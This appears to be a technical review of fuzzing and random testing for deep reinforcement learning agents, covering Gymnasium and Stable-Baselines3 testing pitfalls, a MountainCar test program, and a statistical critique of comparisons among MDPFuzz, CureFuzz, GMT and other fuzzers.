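Studies of the same task sometimes use different settings, which can change the results. Mazouni and Gotlieb let CartPole run for 400 steps, while Zolfagharian and colleagues stopped it at 200, so an agent that drops the pole at step 300 fails the first test and passes the second. For Taxi, Mazouni and Gotlieb enlarged the map to 18 by 13 cells so that nobody could simply list every possible state.

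CARLA setups vary the most between studies. Mazouni and Gotlieb describe a scenario with 406 numbers, and four for each of 100 vehicles would account for nearly all of them. Kang and colleagues use 66, which include the route and the weather. If a fuzzer adds equally strong random noise to every number, the size of the total change grows with the square root of how many numbers there are, so a mutation of 406 numbers moves a scenario about 2.5 times as far as a mutation of 66. Kang and colleagues also tested a different driving agent, Roach, because they couldn't obtain the agents from earlier studies. Crash counts from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

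### Testing an agent on MountainCar

The following program tests a Stable-Baselines3 agent from one chosen starting state. It requires a trained deep Q-network saved as dqn_mountain_car.

```python
import gymnasium as gym
import numpy as np
from stable_baselines3 import DQN

env = gym.make("MountainCar-v0")
model = DQN.load("dqn_mountain_car")

env.reset(seed=0)
env.unwrapped.state = np.array((-0.524, 0.0))
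obs = np.array(env.unwrapped.state, dtype=np.float32)

trajectory = []
terminated = truncated = False
while not (terminated or truncated):
    action, _ = model.predict(obs, deterministic=True)
    action = int(action)
    next_obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    trajectory.append((obs, action, reward, next_obs))
    obs = next_obs

crash = not terminated
```

It works like this:

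1. The program creates the task and loads the policy.
2. The reset function puts the car at a random position. The next line moves it to −0.524 with no speed.
3. The program builds a new first observation, because the one from reset describes the random position.
4. At each step the policy picks an action, the simulator carries it out, and the program records both.
5. The episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. The last line is the oracle, which counts a crash if the car didn't reach the flag.

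A fuzzer repeats everything from the reset onwards, with a different start each time.

Without the setting deterministic=True, which is easy to forget, a Stable-Baselines3 deep Q-network keeps taking occasional random actions, as it did in training. These can hide a failure. In the worked example, the car at −0.524 is stuck only because nothing ever pushes it. If the hand-written rule took a random action on 5% of steps, the car would get a push within the first 80 steps about 93% of the time, and the failure would usually disappear.

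Some tasks also let the tester choose the start through the reset function, but only if the option names are correct. The Gymnasium page for MountainCar gives an example with options called x_init and y_init. With random seed 123, the car starts at −0.4635, which is 68% of the way along the default range from −0.6 to −0.4. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, which covers a closely related task, gives an example with options called low and high, which set a range from −0.7 to −0.5. The same seed puts that car at −0.5635, also 68% of the way along its range. The low and high options therefore moved the start, but x_init and y_init apparently had no effect and produced no error. A tester who copied the first example could run thousands of tests without changing the starting range.

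### State that the tester can't see

Testers can control MountainCar easily because position and velocity determine how the car will move. Most simulators track more information than they return. LunarLander returns eight numbers, but its physics engine also tracks joints and points of contact, so a tester can't recreate a mid-flight state from the eight numbers alone.

Hidden state can also persist after a reset. The Farama Foundation found that LunarLander didn't completely destroy the old simulated world between episodes, so the same start could occasionally lead to a different result. Version 3 of the task fixed this, along with a problem where the optional wind carried over from one episode to the next.

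The code around the simulator adds state of its own. Gymnasium places each task inside wrappers, layers of code that intercept calls to reset and step. The outermost of MountainCar's three wrappers counts steps and, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common*, cuts the episode off at the limit. If a tester moves the car back to −0.526 after 150 steps without calling reset, the hand-written rule needs about 125 more steps but has only 50 left, so the oracle records a crash that the starting position didn't cause. Bypassing the wrappers removes the limit, so the program runs forever if the car gets stuck.

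Wrappers can also stop a change from reaching the task inside them. The program above avoids this by using env.unwrapped. If a tester assigns to env.state instead, Python creates a new variable on the outermost wrapper and the car stays where it was.

### Normalised observations

Many developers rescale observations before the policy sees them, because networks learn more easily when all the inputs are of similar size. The usual formula is

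ô = (o − μ) / σ

where o is the raw observation, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation during training. These two values are as much a part of the policy as the network's weights. In Stable-Baselines3, however, a wrapper called VecNormalize holds them, and the developer has to save them separately.

Suppose the car's velocity had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in training. The normalization wrapper then converts a velocity of 0.04 to 2 before passing it to the network. If the tester loads the network without the wrapper, the network receives 0.04, which in training represented a velocity of 0.0008. The policy acts as if a fast car were almost still, and the fuzzer finds many failures that the agent doesn't have when it runs with the wrapper.

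After loading the wrapper, the tester has to keep the policy fixed by switching off the updates to μ and σ, which are on by default. Otherwise, thousands of unusual starts slowly change what the policy receives, and the same start may pass in the first hour and fail in the tenth.

### How an episode ends

Older versions of Gym marked the end of every episode with a single value, `done`. The Gym documentation lists three possible reasons for an episode ending: the agent solved the task, time ran out, or the physics simulation reached an invalid state. An oracle that uses only this value can't distinguish success from failure or from a broken simulation.

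The developers later split done into two values. "Terminated" means that the task itself ended, and "truncated" that something outside it, usually the time limit, cut the episode short. In the Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes*, they explain that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning had confused the two. The distinction helps testers as well, but the meaning still depends on the task:

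| Task | Terminated | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Reached the flag | Ran out of time, a crash |
| CartPole | Cart or pole past the limit, a crash | Kept the pole up |
| BipedalWalker | Fell, or reached the end of the course | Still walking or standing |

The last line of the program above works for MountainCar, but it would get every ordinary CartPole episode wrong. For BipedalWalker, the tester needs to check how the episode ended. What termination means can also change between versions of the same task. In CarRacing, finishing the track counted as truncation before version 3 and now counts as termination.

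Automatic resets cause a related problem. Stable-Baselines3 usually runs several copies of a task side by side, and each copy starts a new episode as soon as the old one ends, so the observation returned with the final step belongs to the next episode. If the car reaches the flag and the oracle checks whether the last observed position is at least 0.5, it reads the new starting position, which is between −0.6 and −0.4, and counts the success as a crash.

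Before version 1.0, Gymnasium's own vectorized environments, which run several copies of a task in parallel, reset automatically in the same step that an episode ended. Version 1.0 delayed the reset by one step, and since version 1.1 users can choose either method or turn off automatic resets. With the delayed reset, a program that doesn't account for the extra step records the jump from the end of one episode to the start of the next as an ordinary transition. A fuzzer that estimates how unusual each pair of states is, as MDPFuzz does, would include these false transitions in its estimates.

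### Old versions

Researchers often keep using old software so they can test the same agents as earlier studies. Kang and colleagues ran MountainCar on Gymnasium 1.2.2 and Stable-Baselines3 2.7, but BipedalWalker on Gym 0.19.0 and Stable-Baselines3 1.1.0. Their comparison of fuzzers on each task is still fair, since all the fuzzers ran on the same versions for that task, but differences between the two tasks are harder to interpret because the software also differed.

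A new version of a library can change the agent even if the developer's code stays the same. Before version 2.3.0 of Stable Baselines3, a deep Q-network (DQN) with default settings collected 50,000 steps of experience before it began to learn, but since then it has collected only 100. Agents described in two papers as "a DQN with default settings" could therefore have been trained differently.

Updating the physics engine can also change the simulated physics. In Pusher, a simulated robot arm pushes an object to a target. The Farama Foundation found that with version 3 of the MuJoCo physics engine, the object was lighter than air. An agent trained under the older engine could fail there because of this error rather than a flaw in the agent. The developers disabled that combination and corrected the object's weight in a new version of the task. A tester who wants others to reproduce a failure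 therefore has to record the versions of the task, libraries and physics engine, along with the starting state.

### mdpfuzz and Gimitest

Two free tools take over parts of this work. mdpfuzz chooses the starting states, and Gimitest controls what happens around the simulator.

Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote mdpfuzz for their replication of MDPFuzz. In the original code, each task had its own copy of the fuzzer, so adding a task meant rewriting much of the program. The new package separates the two. As PyPI's *Replicate of MDPFuzz* explains, the tester writes an "executor" with functions that:

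- generate a random start
- mutate a start
- load the policy
- run an episode

For MountainCar, the last of these would be much like the program above. The tester passes the executor to a "fuzzer", sets the number of tests, and picks MDPFuzz with its density estimate, MDPFuzz without it, or random testing. All three methods use the same executor, so differences in their results can't come from different ways of running the task.

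The package includes a demonstration that trains a deep Q-network on MountainCar, tests it 2,500 times with random testing and again with MDPFuzz, and plots the failures found. Version 0.0.3 dates from March 2025, and its demonstration still requires Gymnasium 0.29.1 and Stable-Baselines3 2.2.1.

Gimitest leaves the choice of tests to the user. Gross and colleagues built it around the reset and step functions, which nearly every task has. The tool replaces each function with a longer version that calls the tester's code before and after the original:

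| Order | Around reset | Around step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test | Change settings |
| 2 | Change settings | Test |
| 3 | Original reset | Original step |
| 4 | Test | Test |
| 5 | Change settings | Change settings |

The tester fills in only the slots the test needs. To start the car at −0.524, the tester sets its position in the last slot around reset. To strengthen gravity halfway through an episode, the tester changes it in the first slot around step. A separate logger can save every state, action and reward. The policy and simulator need no changes.

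The test after reset runs before the settings change, so a check placed there applies to the original random start, not the chosen one. A tester who wants to confirm the chosen start has to check it later, for instance before the first step.

Gross and colleagues also used Gimitest to attack a MountainCar policy through its observations. After each action, they slightly shifted the observed position and velocity in the direction most likely to change the policy's next choice. Most successful shifts came near the start or while the car was building up speed on the left. The experiment shows where the policy's choices are easy to change, but a changed choice doesn't always make the car miss the flag.

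The tools can work together. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran their CartPole tests through Gimitest and used their own fuzzer to choose the starting states. However, Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, which would be most useful in CARLA because its episodes are slow. Gross and colleagues haven't tried Gimitest with CARLA.

### Randomness and replay

Fixing the random seed makes a failure repeatable only if the simulator uses that seed for every chance event. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the random choices in LunarLander and BipedalWalker this way, so their LunarLander results apply to the policy on only one landscape.

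They found no way to do the same in CARLA because vehicles turn randomly at junctions. If five nearby vehicles each reach a junction with three equally likely exits, a second run from the same start has a 1 in 243 chance of producing the same traffic. A crash that depends on just one of those vehicles' turns would recur in about a third of runs.

A recording still shows how the first crash happened, but it can't show what a retrained policy would do in the same traffic.

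Results in CARLA are also much less stable from one test campaign to the next. Kang and colleagues repeated each twelve-hour campaign five times. The table gives the standard deviation of the crash count as a percentage of the average:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.7% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| MDPFuzz | 1.8% | 9.1% | 55.1% |
| CureFuzz | 2.0% | 0.0% | 41.6% |
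| GMT | 3.3% | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 3.7% | 7.2% | 66.9% |
| Quality-diversity | 1.6% | 3.4% | 68.2% |

(The 0.0% for CureFuzz is probably not a sign of precision. It found 1,000 crashes on average, exactly the number of seeds it started with, which suggests that it had reached a ceiling.)

The large variation in the last column must have something to do with the guided fuzzers, not just CARLA's random traffic. Random testing met the same traffic, and its crash count varied by only 4.5%, less than the 8% or so expected from chance alone for its average of 157 crashes. A guided fuzzer that happens to find a productive seed early keeps returning to it, while one that doesn't may spend hours elsewhere. Random traffic could make this worse by giving a seed a misleadingly low reward. Kang and colleagues changed the fuzzers' random seeds between repeats while the traffic also varied, so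 their data can't separate the two effects.

The quality-diversity method averaged 195 crashes in CARLA over five repeats, with a standard error of about 60. Five repeats are few when results vary this much, and a single campaign could easily rank two fuzzers in the wrong order.

### From simulation to real machines

Kang et al. and Mazouni and Gotlieb ran all their tests in simulation, so their crash counts don't show how many of the failures would happen on a physical machine. Kang et al. warn that tests in simplified environments may overestimate how useful a fuzzer is in practice, and recommend testing under realistic conditions.

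How much a simulator's errors matter can vary even for a single failure, as the hand-written MountainCar rule shows. The car stays below the rule's cut-off speed of 0.0001 and gets stuck if it starts within about 0.00115 of the valley floor. If real gravity were 10% stronger than in the simulator, the failure would hardly change, because that distance would shrink by only about 5% and a car starting at −0.524 would still get stuck.

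If the speed sensor were slightly noisy, with readings typically off by 0.0001, one reading would exceed the cut-off within a few steps. The engine would come on, and the car would escape. The fault would still be in the rule, but a test on the real car would probably never reveal it. Conversely, a delay in the real engine or a worn tyre could cause failures that no simulated start reproduces.

A tester can get some idea of which failures are likely to carry over to a real machine by rerunning each one with slightly different physics and a realistic amount of sensor noise. A failure that persists is a better candidate for an expensive physical test than one that depends on the simulator's exact settings. The reruns can't cover anything the simulator leaves out.

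## Does guided fuzzing find more failures than random testing?

In random testing, the tester repeatedly draws a random starting state and runs the agent from it, with no seed pool, energy or novelty score. To justify the extra work, a guided fuzzer should find more failures than random testing in the same time, or more varied ones. Several studies that introduced fuzzers did not compare them with random testing. Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz only with a version that lacked the density estimate, and He and colleagues compared CureFuzz only with MDPFuzz and GMT.

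Two later studies did include random testing, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict. In their 2024 replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb advise against using MDPFuzz's main feature, its density estimate. Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing in July 2026 and ranked MDPFuzz first.

### Errors in the original code

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more crashes with the density estimate than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb first tried to reproduce this with the released code, which included a version without the estimate only for BipedalWalker. That version still calculated every density and then ignored the result, so it ran as slowly as the full version. When the replication team asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested making them the same way. If the published comparison used such versions, it put the simpler fuzzer at a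 disadvantage, because each fuzzer ran for a fixed number of hours.

The Cooperative Navigation code had a bug in its energy calculation as well as the one that filled the seed pool with final states. The program calculated a slightly shifted start but never ran an episode from it. Even with the seed pool corrected, the program would have run the same start twice and given every seed an energy of zero.

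The team fixed the bugs, wrote proper versions without the density estimate, and ran everything three times. This simpler fuzzer, which relies on reward alone, found more failures than the full version in three of the four tasks. In those three, it ran as many tests in under six hours as the full version ran in twelve. The density estimate helped only in the fourth task, CARLA.

The uncorrected Cooperative Navigation code gave the same ranking as the original paper, but correcting the bugs reversed it. Mazouni and Gotlieb take these results as a sign that the bugs were already in the code during the original experiments, although Pang and colleagues said they had edited the code afterward.

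### Seven tasks with 5,000 tests each

Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and added random testing and three more tasks, CartPole, LunarLander and Taxi. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, which for the fuzzers included the 1,000 random starts that fill their pools. They ran each method five times, or three in CARLA, and compared the medians.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, and all three methods tied in LunarLander. The reward-only fuzzer always found at least as many failures as the full one. It found 175% more in ACAS Xu, though its results there varied widely between runs. It also found 33% more in CARLA, the only task where the density estimate had helped before.

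Every method ran the same number of tests, so speed can't explain these differences. One possible reason is that the density condition adds unfamiliar starts to the pool even when the agent handles them well, so the fuzzer uses some of its mutations on safe regions. Poor settings are a less likely reason, because the team tried 20 combinations of the number of curves and the step size, and none was consistently better.

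The tie in LunarLander is harder to explain. The policy failed from about 0.5% of starts, so random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the failures with four million evenly spaced starts and found them concentrated in certain regions, especially one corner. A fuzzer that mutates promising seeds should do well when failures are clustered like this. Chance alone typically changes a count of 25 by about five, so the comparison could have missed a small advantage but not a large one. Mazouni and Gotlieb call LunarLander by far the hardest of the seven tasks to test, so the tie is a reason to doubt that guidance helps most when failures are rare.

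The Taxi result is also open to doubt. In the quality-diversity study by Mazouni and colleagues, MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures than random testing, with the same number of tests and the same map size. That study counted distinct failing starts. Mutating Taxi's whole-number values can easily recreate an earlier start, and the two studies may have treated these repeats differently.

### Five fuzzers and random testing over twelve hours

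Kang and colleagues limited the time instead of the number of tests, giving each method five twelve-hour runs on each of three tasks. They chose agents that rarely fail under random testing, so that an easy target wouldn't hide the differences between methods. The averages, counting only crashes that the validation policy avoided, were:

| Method | MountainCar: tests | Crashes | BipedalWalker: tests | Crashes | CARLA: tests | Crashes |
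|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
| GMT | 247,001 | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |
| Quality-diversity | 453,012 | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |

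They also give the share of tests that ended in a counted crash:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.91% | 1.81% | 6.61% |
| MDPFuzz | 1.31% | 3.32% | 15.19% |
| CureFuzz | 1.21% | 1.14% | 6.33% |
| GMT | 0.49% | 1.04% | 7.92% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1.21% | 1.32% | 3.81% |
| Quality-diversity | 1.20% | 5.56% | 9.02% |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task. Random testing came second on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it, and fourth in CARLA. On BipedalWalker, random testing found about eight times as many crashes as CureFuzz or GMT.

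### Speed or better starts?

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's lead largely to speed, because a lightweight fuzzer can run more tests in twelve hours. Speed can't explain MDPFuzz's lead over random testing, though, because random testing ran more tests on all three tasks.

The number of crashes is the number of tests multiplied by the share that crash. One method's lead over another is therefore the product of two ratios:

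crashes_A / crashes_B = (tests_A / tests_B) × (share_A / share_B)

For MDPFuzz, the ratios come out as follows:

| MDPFuzz compared with | Task | Tests | Share that crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | MountainCar | 0.71 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| Random testing | BipedalWalker | 0.81 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| Random testing | CARLA | 0.80 | 2.31 | 1.85 |
| Quality-diversity | BipedalWalker | 2.72 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
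| Quality-diversity | CARLA | 0.88 | 1.70 | 1.49 |
| CureFuzz | BipedalWalker | 4.11 | 2.91 | 11.95 |

On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found 49% more crashes than random testing despite running 19% fewer tests, so its advantage came entirely from choosing better starting conditions. It also found more crashes than the quality-diversity method, but this was because it was faster and ran about three times as many tests. The quality-diversity method had the highest share of tests that ended in a crash of any method compared.

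The kind of budget can therefore decide which method wins. With equal numbers of tests on BipedalWalker, the quality-diversity method would find about three times as many crashes as random testing. With equal time, it found 9% fewer. A guided fuzzer wins under a time limit only if

share_guided / share_random > time per test_guided / time per test_random

On BipedalWalker, the quality-diversity method finds 3.07 times as many crashes per test as random testing, but each test takes 3.37 times as long, so it finds slightly fewer crashes in the same time. The method adds about 0.23 seconds to each test. If an episode took one second and this overhead stayed the same, each test would take only 1.23 times as long, and the method would find about 2.5 times as many crashes as random testing in the same time. Mazouni and Gotlieb's budget of 5,000 tests doesn't count this overhead, so it is more suitable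 for a slow simulator than a fast one.

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped early, because they discarded seeds so strictly that they ran out within four hours on MountainCar and within eight on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz averaged 0.50 seconds per test on MountainCar if it ran for the full twelve hours, but at most 0.17 if it ran for only four. Its poor result is therefore partly due to how it managed its seeds. The algorithm that He and colleagues published never removes a seed and stops only at the time limit, so the discarding may have been introduced in the code. Restarting with new seeds would help, but even three such runs on MountainCar would find only about 3,100 crashes, compared with 5,731 for random testing.

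Early stopping also distorts the comparison of how quickly each method finds crashes. Kang and colleagues measure this by the area under a graph of total crashes against time, which is larger if the crashes come early. CureFuzz found its 1,045 MountainCar crashes within four hours, so the remaining eight hours alone should add 8,360 to its area. The published area is 943, apparently because the calculation ended when the fuzzer stopped. This put CureFuzz below GMT, which scored 7,246, when it should have been above.

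The gap is even more extreme on another of their measures, the average number of mutations needed per crash, which on MountainCar is about one for MDPFuzz and nearly 1,000 for GMT. Yet MDPFuzz ran 76 tests per crash and GMT ran 204, less than three times as many. The published measure probably counts the successive mutations between the original seed and the crash, which has no real equivalent for a generator that builds complete starts.

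### Which version of MDPFuzz came first?

The two studies conflict only if Kang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz with its density estimate, and they never state whether they did. They say they adopted the "updated version" because of the replication's finding, which they cite, that simpler fuzzers often do better. But according to PyPI, the replication team's mdpfuzz package can run with or without the estimate, and Kang and colleagues' summary of the method still describes it.

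The running times suggest that the density estimate was switched off. MDPFuzz took only 24% longer than random testing on BipedalWalker, at about 0.12 seconds per test, and 40% longer on MountainCar. In the replication, switching on the density estimate more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA. Kang and colleagues also call the method lightweight and contrast it with fuzzers that spend a long time calculating coverage.

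So the fuzzer that came first in 2026 was probably the one the replication had recommended. If so, both studies found that choosing seeds by energy and keeping those that lower the reward usually finds more failures than random testing, and neither provides evidence that the density estimate helps.

The different versions of MDPFuzz may also explain why CureFuzz beat it in one study and lost to it in another. On BipedalWalker, He and colleagues found about five times as many crashes with CureFuzz as with MDPFuzz, while Kang and colleagues found about twelve times as many with MDPFuzz as with CureFuzz. He and colleagues built on Pang and colleagues' original MDPFuzz program, according to soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*. In twelve hours on BipedalWalker, the version that Kang and colleagues used completed 54 times as many tests as the original. He and colleagues therefore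 probably compared CureFuzz with a very slow version of MDPFuzz.

The original program may not have chosen its starts much better than chance either. About 1.9% of its tests on BipedalWalker ended in a crash, compared with 1.8% of random tests in a later study that probably used the same downloaded policy. The comparison is rough because the later study also excluded starts that its validation policy couldn't solve.

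### When are two crashes different?

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as distinct if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. In their example, a car hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the distance and once because it reacted too slowly. Those are different faults, but the rule would also count the crashes as distinct if the car had misjudged the distance both times. With continuous positions and speeds, nearly every start is new, so the rule removes little more than exact repeats.

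This inflates the counts for every method, but probably more for fuzzers that mutate seeds, because a mutated start lies close to its parent, while random testing draws each start independently. In the algorithm as Mazouni and Gotlieb describe it, random starts that have already failed stay in the initial pool. If the 2026 version works the same way, about 16 of the 1,000 initial BipedalWalker seeds were known failures, and each could produce many near-copies that count as unique crashes.

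To measure variety, Kang and colleagues used two scores from Bartlett and colleagues. Both compress the crashes into fewer numbers with principal component analysis, then sort them into clusters. Input diversity is the number of clusters among the starting states that led to crashes, and output diversity is the number among the crash trajectories. The averages over five runs were:

| Method | MountainCar: input | Output | BipedalWalker: input | Output | CARLA: input | Output |
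|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| GMT | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

SeqDivFuzz had an output diversity of 2.0 on BipedalWalker. One passage in the paper gives this figure as 8, but the table lists 8.0 as the input diversity. SeqDivFuzz therefore found crashes on varied landscapes, but the robot fell in much the same ways.

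MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing in both CARLA and BipedalWalker, but its lower scores for output diversity suggest that it did not find more kinds of crash. In CARLA, it found nearly twice as many crashes but scored 2.0 for diversity, compared with 6.2 for random testing. In BipedalWalker, it found 49% more crashes but scored 13.0, compared with 15.8.

The scores need caution, however, because of how Kang and colleagues choose the number of clusters. They use the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close each crash is to others in its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster. The coefficient requires at least two clusters, so the lowest possible score is 2.0, even for crashes that are all alike. Twenty of the 36 scores in the table are exactly 2.0. The method also uses a threshold of 20% improvement in the coefficient, presumably before it accepts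 more clusters. If so, no larger number could pass once two clusters score above about 0.83, because the coefficient can't exceed 1.

The number of clusters also doesn't measure how widely the crashes are spread. Suppose one tester finds 100 crashes spaced evenly along a road, and another finds 100 crashes in ten tight groups. The first set has no natural clusters and may get the minimum score of 2, while the second gets 10. Random testing received the minimum input score on all three tasks, although it samples the whole range of starts. If Kang and colleagues clustered each method's crashes separately, CureFuzz's score of 12.0 in CARLA could partly reflect a dozen seeds that each produced a group of similar mutations.

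Mazouni and Gotlieb compared the variety of failures by plotting them in two dimensions. In CARLA and Cooperative Navigation, random testing's failures were widely scattered, while the fuzzers' failures clustered in areas that random testing had covered less. In four other tasks, the failures from all three methods had much the same spread. The plots give no sign that the fuzzers found a wider range of failures, though two-dimensional plots can hide a lot of structure, especially for CARLA, where each scenario is described by 406 numbers.

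Kang and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the failing starts from different methods, and they recommend combining fuzzers because each seems to find different crashes. This may be good advice, but low overlap is weak evidence for it, because two runs of the same method can also overlap very little. BipedalWalker has so many possible landscapes that two random-testing campaigns of 444,764 tests each would share only about 180 landscapes and perhaps three crashes. Measuring the overlap between two runs of the same fuzzer would be a useful check.

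### How certain are the rankings?

The rankings in CARLA are uncertain because results varied widely between runs. MDPFuzz found 134 more crashes than random testing, but that difference is less than two standard errors, which is not convincing after only five runs. The number of tests that MDPFuzz completed also varied by 33% between runs, compared with less than 4% for every other method. Kang and colleagues don't explain why.

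Dividing each lead by its standard error gives:

| Comparison with random testing | Difference in crashes | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz, MountainCar | +130 | 84 | 1.6 |
| MDPFuzz, BipedalWalker | +3,919 | 487 | 8.0 |
| MDPFuzz, CARLA | +134 | 72 | 1.9 |
| GMT, CARLA | +31 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Quality-diversity, CARLA | +38 | 60 | 0.6 |

BipedalWalker is the only task on which MDPFuzz has a clear lead when each task is considered separately. Kang and colleagues report that a Wilcoxon signed-rank test found MDPFuzz significantly better than every other method. With five pairs of runs per task, the ordinary two-sided version of that test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it couldn't reach their 5% level on any single task. They give one overall grade per method, which suggests that they pooled the 15 runs from all three tasks. Their result supports an overall advantage,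 but not a significant one on each task.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that guidance becomes more important as tasks get more complex, citing the quality-diversity method's rise to second place in CARLA. But its lead over random testing there could easily be due to chance. GMT provides better evidence because it found 20% more crashes than random testing in nearly the same number of tests, with fairly stable results.

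Their explanation for the difference between tasks is also doubtful. They suggest random testing does well on simple tasks because failures are easy to find there, but the CARLA agent failed most often, crashing in about one random test in 15, compared with one in 55 on BipedalWalker and one in 109 on MountainCar. A simpler explanation for why guidance is worthwhile in CARLA is that episodes take so long there that the overhead hardly matters.

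The size of MDPFuzz's lead is also uncertain on BipedalWalker, where its results look strongest. Before a separate experiment on retraining, Kang and colleagues ran the methods on the same task for twelve hours and recorded 8,952 crashes for MDPFuzz and 4,399 for random testing. That is a lead of 103%, instead of the 49% in the main comparison. Random testing's counts had varied by less than 1% in the main comparison, so chance can't explain its drop from 8,026 to 4,399, and something in the set-up must have changed.

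### Random testing as a baseline

Even so, the results are a strong reason to include random testing in every evaluation. Bartlett and colleagues, for example, found up to 83% more unique failures in a driving task than an earlier tool called INDAGO, but a tester deciding whether to use either tool also needs to know how many failures random testing would have found. CureFuzz beat MDPFuzz in 2024, yet drawing starts at random found more crashes than CureFuzz in Kang and colleagues' tasks.

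Random testing is a useful baseline only if it runs under the same conditions as the guided method. Giamattei and colleagues found unequal conditions in an earlier driving study, whose random tester had no collision sensors.

Random testing also estimates the failure rate, which guided fuzzing can't do directly. If 1.81% of random BipedalWalker starts lead to a counted crash, a developer can expect about the same rate from new starts drawn in the same way. With 444,764 tests, the margin of error is about 0.04 percentage points. MDPFuzz's 3.32% doesn't estimate the failure rate for such starts.

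Guided fuzzing usually requires some random tests to fill the seed pool. Applying the oracle to those episodes too takes almost no extra work and gives the tester a first estimate of the failure rate and a crash share to compare with the fuzzer's.

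## What do the failures say about robustness, and does retraining on them help?

A failure rate over ordinary starts is only one meaning of robustness. People also use the word for how badly an agent can do from the worst permitted start, and for how much its result changes when the start or an observation shifts slightly. If F(s) is the probability of failure from a start s and r(s) is the total reward, the hand-written MountainCar rule gives these values:

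| Quantity | Definition | MountainCar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Average of F(s) over ordinary starts | About 1.15% |
| Worst case | Lowest r(s) over the permitted starts | −200, a failure |
| Sensitivity | Largest change in r(s) when s moves by at most ε | About 70 points for ε = 0.001 |

Failure rate, worst case and sensitivity can give opposite results for the same agent. An agent that fails from one start in a million has a very low failure rate but the same worst case as the MountainCar rule. A car whose engine never comes on fails from every start, yet its sensitivity is zero because a small shift doesn't change the outcome.

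### What a crash count measures

A fuzzer's crash count doesn't estimate any of the three, because the fuzzer looks for hard starts on purpose. Suppose 2% of ordinary starts fall in a hard region, and the agent fails from half of those and from no others. Its failure rate is then 1%. Suppose also that a fuzzer runs 60% of its tests in the hard region and draws the other 40% at random from all starts.

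The developer then retrains the agent on the crashes. Inside the hard region, the agent now fails from only 10% of starts. But it has also begun to fail from half the starts in a new region, which contains 4% of ordinary starts. The fuzzer starts again from its old seeds and divides its tests as before:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Crashes in 10,000 random tests | 100 | 220 |
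| Crashes in 10,000 fuzzer tests | 3,040 | 688 |

The fuzzer finds 77% fewer crashes, although the agent has become more than twice as likely to fail.

A tester can correct for uneven sampling if the chance of picking each start is known. Let p(s) be the density of a start under ordinary conditions and q(s) its density under the tester's method. The estimated failure rate over N tests is

(1/N) Σᵢ F(sᵢ) · p(sᵢ) / q(sᵢ)

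In the example before retraining, 60.8% of the fuzzer's tests fall in a region that contains 2% of ordinary starts, so each crash there counts as 0.02 / 0.608, or about 0.033 of a crash. The 3,040 crashes then add up to 100, which gives the correct rate of 1%. Uesato and colleagues designed their adversarial search to give unbiased failure probabilities, and it estimated them orders of magnitude faster than ordinary evaluation. The same correction is hard to apply to MDPFuzz or CureFuzz because q(s) depends on every seed in the pool and changes after each test.

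One valid crash is enough to show that the agent can fail in the worst case, and further crashes don't strengthen that conclusion. The total number of crashes doesn't measure the agent's sensitivity either. MDPFuzz's energy estimates sensitivity, but only around the seeds and in one random direction at a time.

A fuzzer that finds no crashes provides even less evidence about robustness, because it may have run all its tests in a region where the agent does well. If 10,000 random tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but the same result from a fuzzer gives no such limit.

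### Attacks, robust training and proofs

Other methods address the worst case more directly:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A failure rate with a margin of error | Very rare failures |
| Fuzzing | That particular failures exist | How common they are |
| Adversarial evaluation | That the worst case is at least this bad | Whether a stronger attack exists |
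| Robust training | Nothing by itself, since the new policy still needs testing | How robust the policy is |
| Formal verification | That no failure is possible within a stated set | Anything outside the set or the model |

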